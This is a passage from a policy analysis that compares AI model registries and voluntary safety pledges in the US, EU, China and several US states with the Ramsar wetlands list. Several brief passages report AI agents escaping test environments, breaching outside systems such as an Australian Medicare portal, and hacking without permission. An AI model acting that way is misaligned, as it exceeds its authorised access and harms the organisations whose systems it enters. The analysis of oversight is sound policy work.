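The framework is a form of nomination-based listing, since the process begins only when a developer comes forward. A government can judge for itself whether a wetland meets the nine Ramsar criteria, but an AI developer cannot read the NSA's threshold, and officials share test results only "as appropriate". The order also defines the threshold by cyber abilities alone, so a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

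The government finished the framework in August but decided to share its details only with the companies involved, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. People who had attended briefings described some of the contents for Axios' *Scoop*. A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The exclusion of open models leaves a large gap in coverage. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the review together.

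Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. This makes it more likely that the government tests what customers will use. But a developer that submits a nearly finished model has less time to fix problems the testers find, and more to lose by delaying the launch.

It is hard to tell who takes part now. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House meeting on the framework on 4 August. Those five are the most likely participants, but a company can attend a briefing without later submitting a model. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. There is no public count of the models that developers have submitted to the US government, whereas anyone can look up how many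 wetlands India has listed and when.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed a second voluntary scheme, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the accord to machines that outperform humans (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

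Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Downs and colleagues would expect a text with this origin to contain promises that the companies thought they could easily keep. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the meeting but did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the accord's four points. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the government in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

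| Point | What each company agreed to in September | What it agreed to in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
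| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The December dates make the accord easier to check, because each company should have an auditor by 1 January. But a company can keep its December promise by signing a contract, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also chooses its own auditor. A Ramsar Advisory Mission likewise depends on the government's invitation, but its report eventually becomes public, whereas the accord's four points send the auditor's findings to the company's board and do not require publication.

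The board committee may matter more than the other three points. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could spot the problem but no one with the power to make executives act. A committee of independent directors could have that power. The committee is also the only point for which the companies promised in December merely to "aim" for a date.

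The government announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord states that it may make sense "over time" to turn its four steps into laws and regulations (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

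Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose duties include overseeing the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Congress has given the task force no powers of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At its first official meeting on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on risks but did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

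### Who signed what

A separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), ten companies and six countries signed it, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but setting no shared limits on risk. The US Treasury secretary joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed.

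The table compares these schemes for some of the best-known developers. "Not named" means only that the press reports on the August meeting do not mention the company.

| Company | August meeting on the US framework | Joint Commitment | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attended | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Attended | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Attended | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Attended | Signed | Did not sign |
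| Nvidia | Attended | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | Not named | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Not named | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Not named | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Not named | Did not sign | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not named | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Fourteen companies signed the Joint Commitment or the Paris Call, but only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Counting all fourteen overstates coverage of frontier models, because the Paris signatories include Hugging Face, a platform where others share models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot signed neither.

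Each scheme lists companies rather than models, so when Google signs an accord, an outsider cannot tell whether the promises cover a model that Google uses only internally. A Ramsar listing, by contrast, identifies the wetland that the government's promises cover.

### What audits of earlier pledges found

The 2026 schemes are too new to judge by results, but researchers have audited two earlier rounds of pledges. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have experts test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models.

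*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero in this audit does not prove that a company's security was poor, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public. Wang and colleagues counted good practice that companies could point to, so silence lowered a company's score, whereas it helps a government's record in the Ramsar damage files. Their method encourages companies to publish more, but it also rewards those that are good at describing themselves.

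At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four others joined them later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model. By late 2025, well after the deadline, only 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

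Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored those 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to specify the capability level at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown risks.

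These omissions limit what anyone can conclude about whether the companies kept their promises. If a company never names the point at which it would pause, no one can show that it broke a promise to pause, just as it is hard to show that a government failed to "promote" a wetland's conservation. Downs and colleagues would say that the companies made shallow promises.

Chayes and Chayes could offer a different explanation, that companies were writing such documents for the first time, without an agreed standard. Stelling and colleagues found some support for this. A company that adopted the best practices already present across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the gap could close if companies copied one another. Some criteria may also be too strict for a young field. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail because thousands of valves have failed, but nobody has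 comparable data on AI catastrophes.

Wang and colleagues scored disclosure and Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so neither audit measured what companies did when a promise became inconvenient. The two audits' percentages are also not comparable, so they don't show that companies kept their White House pledges better than their Seoul ones.

### A breach that Australia learned of three months later

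A 2026 incident shows how much can depend on a company's decision to report. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

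It is unclear from the public dates how much of the delay came after OpenAI knew what had happened. If the company noticed late, the remedy would be better monitoring, which the Joint Commitment covers. If it noticed early and waited, the remedy would be a deadline for telling those affected, which the Joint Commitment lacks. The order of 2 June would not have helped either, since it covers US government access to models before release, not incidents abroad.

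Article 3.2 of the Ramsar Convention requires governments to report damage "without delay", which is more than OpenAI had promised Australia under either of the new American schemes. But most governments have been slow to report damage, so a similar written duty on OpenAI might not have shortened the wait much unless someone penalised the delay.

Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident during testing. Both companies have been more forthcoming than most Ramsar members, perhaps because the victims of a hack may discover it and go public first, while a damaged wetland has no comparable victim to report it.

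In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. Without a legal duty to report, the system would rely on companies' willingness to do so, although some laws, including California's, already require disclosure of certain incidents.

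### Toothless, or voluntary in name only?

Some critics of these schemes say nothing forces companies to keep their promises. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, Duball reports. The French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. Other critics say the US framework is voluntary only in name because companies are afraid to refuse.

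*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that officials now decide when a powerful model may reach the public, as they would under a licensing system. Its evidence is mostly events in June and July 2026. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

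Government contracts add to the pressure to join. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, partly over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress believes that OpenAI drew a lesson from Anthropic's treatment. Business lawyers have made milder versions of the argument. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation could become nearly compulsory in practice because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and attention from national security officials. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* predicts that participation may become an industry norm, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much machinery it sets up. The framework's secrecy may also push companies to join, since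 a developer that stays out cannot read the rules its competitors are following.

This evidence has limits. The June export controls used separate legal powers, and the government did not finish the framework until August, so the controls cannot have been a punishment for refusing to join it. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Center infers OpenAI's motives from the order of events, though OpenAI's statement confirms that the government asked for the limited launch. Microsoft and Amazon went to the White House but declined to sign the Joint Commitment, and there are no reports that the government penalised them.

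The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different things. The pressure on companies mostly affects whether they give officials access to a model and when they release it. They have faced no similar pressure to fix problems their own staff find or to give an auditor full access. In the earlier example of a government with three wetlands, a penalty for leaving sites off the list would have changed nothing at the sites themselves, because a promise changes behaviour only if there is a penalty for breaking it.

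The American arrangements also lack a full compliance mechanism. The Commerce Department can impose a severe consequence, as it did to Anthropic, but the government has not published the standard that a model must meet. The accord's auditors could find that a company had broken its promises, but the accord specifies no consequence for this.

The Center for American Progress warns that discretion would let a president secretly choose "trusted partners" that suit him, for example by giving one political party early access before an election. Even without abuse, companies cannot plan to meet a standard they cannot read, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally. The think tank wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to public disclosure and court review.

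Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing AI development, both called the accord a start. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions open. Chayes and Chayes would recognise the hope that a modest agreement will lead to a stronger one, as happened with the ozone treaties. The companies added dates within ten weeks of signing, faster than anything in the history of the Ramsar Convention, though penalties would be harder to add.

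### The four tests

Nobody outside the US framework can calculate what share of qualifying models developers have submitted, because outsiders cannot count the submissions and the threshold for qualifying is classified. For the Ramsar list, only the number of qualifying sites is unknown. Company participation is better documented. Most of the leading American developers have signed at least one scheme, and the largest visible gap is among Chinese developers.

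Without public entries, it is hard to assess whether the schemes keep their information up to date. The US framework provides for a review before a model's first release, but the order does not require a developer to come back when it updates the model. The Joint Commitment is better designed for keeping information current because companies promised to monitor models during training and after deployment, though mainly their auditors will be able to see whether they do.

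The first good evidence of whether the companies follow through should arrive in early 2027. By then each of the six should have named an auditor and begun work on its standards, and outsiders could compare their approaches. It would be most useful to know what access the auditors received, whether they could test models before release, and whether any company delayed a launch because of the auditors' findings. A company could meet every deadline in December and January without providing any of this information.

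There is almost no evidence of the schemes' effects beyond individual cases, such as the security flaws that OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT Agent. Statistical comparison of signatories with other developers will also be difficult. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had recently disclosed incidents. If companies joined because of such incidents, the comparison could make the commitment look harmful.

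The planned reporting system would make evaluation harder still, because recorded incidents could rise even if models behaved better. An evaluator would need to count something that does not depend on companies' willingness to report, such as intrusions that victims discovered themselves.

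## Compulsory registers of AI systems as a comparison

Compulsory registers offer a way to check whether the gaps in the US testing framework and the Joint Commitment exist because companies can legally stay out. China has run one for AI services since the early 2020s, the European Union and several American states have created their own registration duties, and the British and US governments have told their departments to list the algorithms they use. Some of these lists are long, but others were nearly empty for years, even though all of them are compulsory.

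### What the proposals asked for

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed a registration threshold near or slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers of models above it would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to the government in confidence, but not hand over the model itself. Using an unregistered model would also be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

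Hadfield and colleagues expected most companies that registered to mean no harm. They saw this as a benefit because the few that stayed out would then merit police scrutiny. That works only if officials can learn in some other way that an unregistered model exists.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed design, with Hadfield as a co-author. Before releasing a qualifying model to the public, a developer would report:

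- the company's details, and whether the weights are open
- the number of parameters, the computing power used and the general architecture
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the hardware, and the security protecting the model
- the results of the developer's own tests
- what the model does, and how the developer monitors it after release

The developer would have to confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Similar models could share a family entry to limit paperwork. Registration would not be a licence, so officials could not refuse an entry because they thought the model was dangerous. The duty to register would begin only with public release, so a model the company used only internally could stay off the register.

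McKernon and colleagues wanted buyers to do most of the enforcing. A phone maker or search engine would have to check that the AI model in its product was registered, or pay a fine. The government would need few inspectors, because an unregistered developer would lose its business customers. Developers would also face fines set as a percentage of annual turnover. Similar checks already exist in the United States, where pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner, and employers who use the E-Verify system check that a new worker may work in the country. But because nearly everything in the AI register would be confidential, a buyer could check that an entry existed but not whether it was true.

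### Burden, leaks and early lock-in

McKernon and colleagues would limit the burden on companies and officials by asking only for information that developers already have. Under China's more demanding procedure, officials in Beijing had cut the average filing time to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and they presented this as an improvement. The voluntary American review lasts 30 days at most. A registration form that requires no tests should be quicker than either.

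Leaks are a harder problem, because a good register would collect in one place the training methods that rivals want, the locations of valuable hardware, and test results that might show a criminal what a model can be made to do. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let the public see only whether a given model is registered. But then nobody outside government could point out a false statement in the confidential entries. Outsiders could report damage at Ramsar wetlands partly because anyone can look up which sites a government has promised to protect.

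The remaining worry is early lock-in, meaning that a law written for one generation of models is hard to change for the next. McKernon and colleagues left safety standards out of their design because they thought the tests of the time too immature to enforce. But their threshold has the same weakness. They wanted to set it just above the best models of 2024, using size, computing power and training data as rough signs of ability, and models have since improved so much that this line would now be in the wrong place. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that no model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reporting, but the number remains in use. The order inspired the high thresholds in American state bills,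 according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### China's filings

A shorter review, Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024), called China's rules the earliest and most comprehensive of their kind. Since March 2022, companies there whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the authorities and assess their security, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). These include algorithms that choose short videos, rank search results or suggest products. In January 2023 similar duties began for "deep synthesis", software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people. Measures on generative AI services followed later that year. On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, moved all these filings into a single online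 system that the public can search, according to its notice.

The counts for generative AI come from the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) and, for the earlier date, from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Total by | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
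| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

An app that merely connects to a model somebody else has filed needs only the simpler local registration. Companies completed about 37 national filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

These totals are cumulative, so they do not show how many services still operate. They also do not show how much of the frontier the register covers. The latest additions include three services that run on phones and one designed to talk like a person, while a model that a company never offers to the Chinese public need not be registered. Still, the duty to file applies to companies that voluntary schemes missed, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which cannot lawfully offer a chatbot to the public in China without filing.

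Under a 2024 technical standard, companies filing an AI service in China were to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and make sure that at least 90% of the answers were acceptable. Officials review the results before the service opens, looking mostly for unlawful or politically sensitive content. Convergence Analysis concluded that the register was above all a way of aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Checking what a chatbot says about politics reveals little about whether it could help someone attack a power grid.

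Officials also look for companies that have not filed. Failure to file was one of the main targets of a campaign that began in April 2026. In its first stage, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total is several times the number of filed services, but it covers every kind of offence, so it can't show how many products were missing from the register. The second stage focused on fake news, impersonation and harm to children, and the authorities dealt with about 2,400 more sites and apps, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

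China has also adopted something close to the buyer checks that McKernon and colleagues proposed. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, and Huawei's app store now checks filings before it accepts a generative AI app. This lets app stores and customers notice a missing number without an inspector.

Keeping entries current may be the weak point. In September and October 2026 the regulator recorded 133 new filings and one changed entry. More than 1,100 services were already on the list, so one change per service per year would have produced about 185 changes in those two months. Perhaps the details on file are so basic that they rarely change, or companies improve their models without reporting it. In a 2024 comment on Convergence Analysis' review, a reader pointed out that if companies decide what counts as a new version, they can avoid a new entry by keeping the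 old name.

### The European Union's two lists

The AI Act creates two quite different lists, one of which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for training computation. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

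The important difference from Ramsar is that the Commission can place a model in this category on its own initiative, even if the developer says nothing or the model is below the threshold. The Commission must also publish a list of such models and keep it up to date.

Developers have some choice in how they show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Commission endorsed a code of practice in 2025, and signing it gives a company a recognised way to meet its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta gained less by refusing than it would have under a purely voluntary scheme, because the Act still binds it and the Commission can ask it for other evidence of compliance.

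The Act's other list is a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. Systems are registered by use rather than by model, so hundreds of entries could rely on one frontier model that has no entry of its own. Each entry gives basic information, and Convergence Analysis described the database as mainly a contact directory. The public cannot see entries for police, border and asylum systems, where mistakes may do the most harm.

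Compulsory registration was due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for most of the uses the Act lists, because the technical standards were late. Even on the original timetable, the database would have had only four months of compulsory entries by December 2026, too short a record to judge. The same proposal would have ended the Act's requirement that companies register systems whose purpose is on its list even when they decide those systems are not high-risk. Without those entries, outsiders could not see which companies had exempted themselves.

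### California, New York and Illinois

American states regulate the largest developers by requiring them to publish documents, and no state keeps a full register of models. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. It must publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It also sends a state office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which fills a gap in McKernon's design. It has 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

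An early dispute showed how much depends on the company's own wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. SB 53 had turned a voluntary document, written by OpenAI itself, into an enforceable promise, and the group could make its accusation only because the document was public.

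New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up a state office to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

Neither state makes developers hire outside auditors. Legislators in both included that requirement in a draft and then removed it, according to CSIS, and the final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used one. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, according to the monthly bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. If the law takes effect as written, researchers could compare developers' reports from before and after outside evaluation began. The comparison would be imperfect because the largest developers operate in all three states and may well apply the strictest rule everywhere.

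CSIS found that the toughest state bills failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. A compulsory promise can therefore be as shallow as a voluntary one, in Downs and colleagues' sense. These laws may not last, because an executive order of December 2025 created a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

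### Governments that did not fill in their own registers

Public bodies provide the clearest evidence of what happens when nobody enforces a duty. McKernon and colleagues trace the first significant register to New York City, where a 2019 mayoral order required city agencies to list the algorithms that affected the public. Britain and the US federal government then tried the same thing on a larger scale.

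The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a public form on which officials describe an algorithm that influences decisions about people or interacts with them directly. The government introduced it in 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By late November only nine records existed, and the *Guardian* reported that no Whitehall department had registered any use since the rule changed. The government published 14 more records in December. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, counted 33 records in January 2025.

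Those 33 records can't be a full list. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 37% of 87 government bodies said they were already using AI. Not every use falls within the standard, so the two figures don't give a compliance rate. Making the standard mandatory had no visible effect for nine months, and the records then appeared within weeks of an embarrassing newspaper story. Departments may have been preparing them all along, but the timing fits the view that outside attention mattered more than the rule.

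US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress put the duty into law in 2022. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 23 of them. Twenty had listed a total of about 1,200 current or planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had missing or inaccurate information, and some entries turned out not to be AI.

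The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as the government's combined list from the year before. Agencies were adopting AI quickly, but the White House had also issued stricter instructions, and the totals do not show how much of the growth came from new technology and how much from better reporting. The Ramsar damage files likewise do not separate changes in damage from changes in reporting.

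These results may not carry over directly to companies. A department earns nothing by registering, and its staff may not know which of their software counts as AI, whereas a frontier developer knows what it has built. As with the wetland paperwork, though, a lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Whether anyone checks

| Scheme | Coverage | Currency | Follow-through | Effect |
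|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI | 1,245 public services; internal models outside | One changed entry in two months | Review before launch; sweeps and app-store checks | Unmeasured |
| EU, most powerful models | Commission can add a model itself | Two weeks to notify | Fines possible from August 2026 | Too early |
| EU, high-risk database | By use, not by model; some entries secret | Too early | Too early | Too early |
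| California | Largest developers, including internal use | New report with each major model change | Attorney general can sue | Hard to separate from existing practice |
| New York | Largest developers | Starts in 2027 | Starts in 2027 | Starts in 2027 |
| UK departments | 33 records by January 2025 | Unclear | No penalty | Unmeasured |
| US agencies | 20 of 23 filed; most lists flawed | Yearly | Auditors can criticise, not punish | Unmeasured |

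In the compulsory schemes that worked worst, as in the voluntary ones, nobody compared the list with what actually existed and acted on the differences. It helps to distinguish whether the law requires anyone to join from whether anyone verifies what they submit, because the words "compulsory" and "voluntary" blur these two causes.

| | Little or no checking | Regular checking |
|---|---|---|
| **Joining is optional** | Seoul pledges: 12 of 20 companies had published a framework by late 2025 | Ramsar: staff check each new sheet |
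| **Joining is required** | UK records: none from Whitehall in nine months | Chinese filings: 1,245 |

The results in the left-hand column suggest that a legal duty is not enough. Companies that had only promised to publish a safety framework did better than departments that were required to publish a record. The comparison is rough, because the companies had chosen to make their promise and each needed only one document, whereas the departments had to search their own software. China's result is also hard to attribute to either cause alone, because China combines a legal duty with a review before launch, searches for missing companies and the power to shut a service down.

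Checking did not keep the Ramsar list current, because staff examine a sheet only when a government sends one and cannot make it send an update. China's review also takes place at registration, which may be why so few entries change. McKernon's twice-yearly confirmation would keep entries current only if someone sampled the confirmations and compared them with the models customers were using.

A voluntary registry could check its entries and remove any that a developer failed to renew, which would make it much more accurate and current without any new law. Finding developers that never joined is a separate task, and the registry could do nothing about them. Large customers could press such companies to join by refusing to buy from unlisted developers, and a government could adopt that rule for its own purchases without making registration compulsory for anyone.

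## How listing an AI model differs from listing a wetland

A customer that refuses to buy unlisted models has to be able to tell whether the model on offer is the one on the list. This is rarely difficult with wetlands. Moreton Bay has one location, belongs to one country and appears on satellite images whether or not Australia has updated its information sheet. A file of weights has no fixed location and can exist in thousands of slightly different versions, so the Ramsar record is in some respects too optimistic a guide to model registries. But only a few companies can train a leading model, and they need enormous data centres, so in other respects the record is too pessimistic.

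### One file in many countries

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can have an exact copy running in another country within hours. McKernon and colleagues point out that if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability, there is no single point at which anyone could cut off access.

In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare these models with the Huawei equipment that American phone carriers bought and later had to replace. Models are harder to trace than radios on a tower, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products whose users never learn where it came from.

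Airbnb, one of the companies the committees investigated, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb said it had paid no Chinese developer and had no contract with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use such models. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of part of the report. But download figures are not a much better measure, because one download may serve millions of people while another may go unused.

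If Alibaba listed Qwen in a registry, an official could read an accurate description of the model file and still learn nothing about Airbnb's assistant, which uses Qwen. It would also be unclear which government should act on a problem with the assistant, since Alibaba is in China, the servers are in the United States and the guest could be anywhere. For nearly all Ramsar sites, it is clear which state is responsible.

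Withdrawing from a registry would also have different consequences. When Russia left the convention, its 35 listed wetlands stayed in Russia, where satellites can still observe them. If a developer withdrew an open-weight model from a registry, copies would keep running elsewhere, perhaps under other names. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction could affect only future releases.

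These differences make promises about open-weight models harder to keep than promises about wetlands. A government that has neglected a marsh can start looking after it next year, but a developer that promised to monitor how people use its model, or to withdraw it if it proved dangerous, cannot do either once others have the weights. An entry for an open-weight model could sensibly include only promises about what the developer does before release, such as testing.

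Decisions made abroad can harm wetlands too, so the difference is partly one of degree. Ukraine's canal threatened Romania's part of the Danube Delta, and Romania could not have prevented this by managing its own site differently. But Romania knew which state was digging, and both belonged to a treaty under which it could complain. According to press reports cited by the House chairmen, an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Listing that model in a registry would not have helped the banks find out who was running it.

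### When a changed model needs a new entry

People who download models also change them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, counts a model as derived only if it reuses another's weights, not just its architecture or code. One language model from IBM had 18 direct descendants on Hugging Face, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Five came from further training, and the other 13 were compressed versions, which need less memory and behave much like the original.

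Requiring a full registry entry for every version of a model would create too much paperwork. McKernon and colleagues note that GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it in 2020 and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. They propose a rule borrowed from American drug regulation, in which different strengths of a medicine with the same active ingredient can share one registration. A developer would file a full submission only if a new version exceeded the best in its family by about 20% in size, computing power, training data or some dangerous ability. Otherwise it would report only the version's name. Any model released more than two years after the family's first entry would start a new family.

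Under this scheme a developer would save work by putting everything it makes into one family. McKernon and colleagues would discourage this by holding every member of a family to the strictest rules that apply to any of them. That works only if registration imposes substantial duties. In a voluntary registry with few duties, a company would lose little by registering one very large family.

The European Union uses a different test for when a modified model counts as new. An outsider who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Further training by the original developer never creates a new model, however much the model changes, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI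 Models* (2025).

A dispute in March 2026 shows how the European test would work. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor later said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If the base took 1 unit of computing, Cursor added about 3. The threshold would be a third of a unit, so Cursor used about nine times that amount, and Composer 2 would count as a new model.

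Cursor might not have known how much computation Moonshot used. In that case, according to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission substitutes a fixed number, which is a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful class of model.

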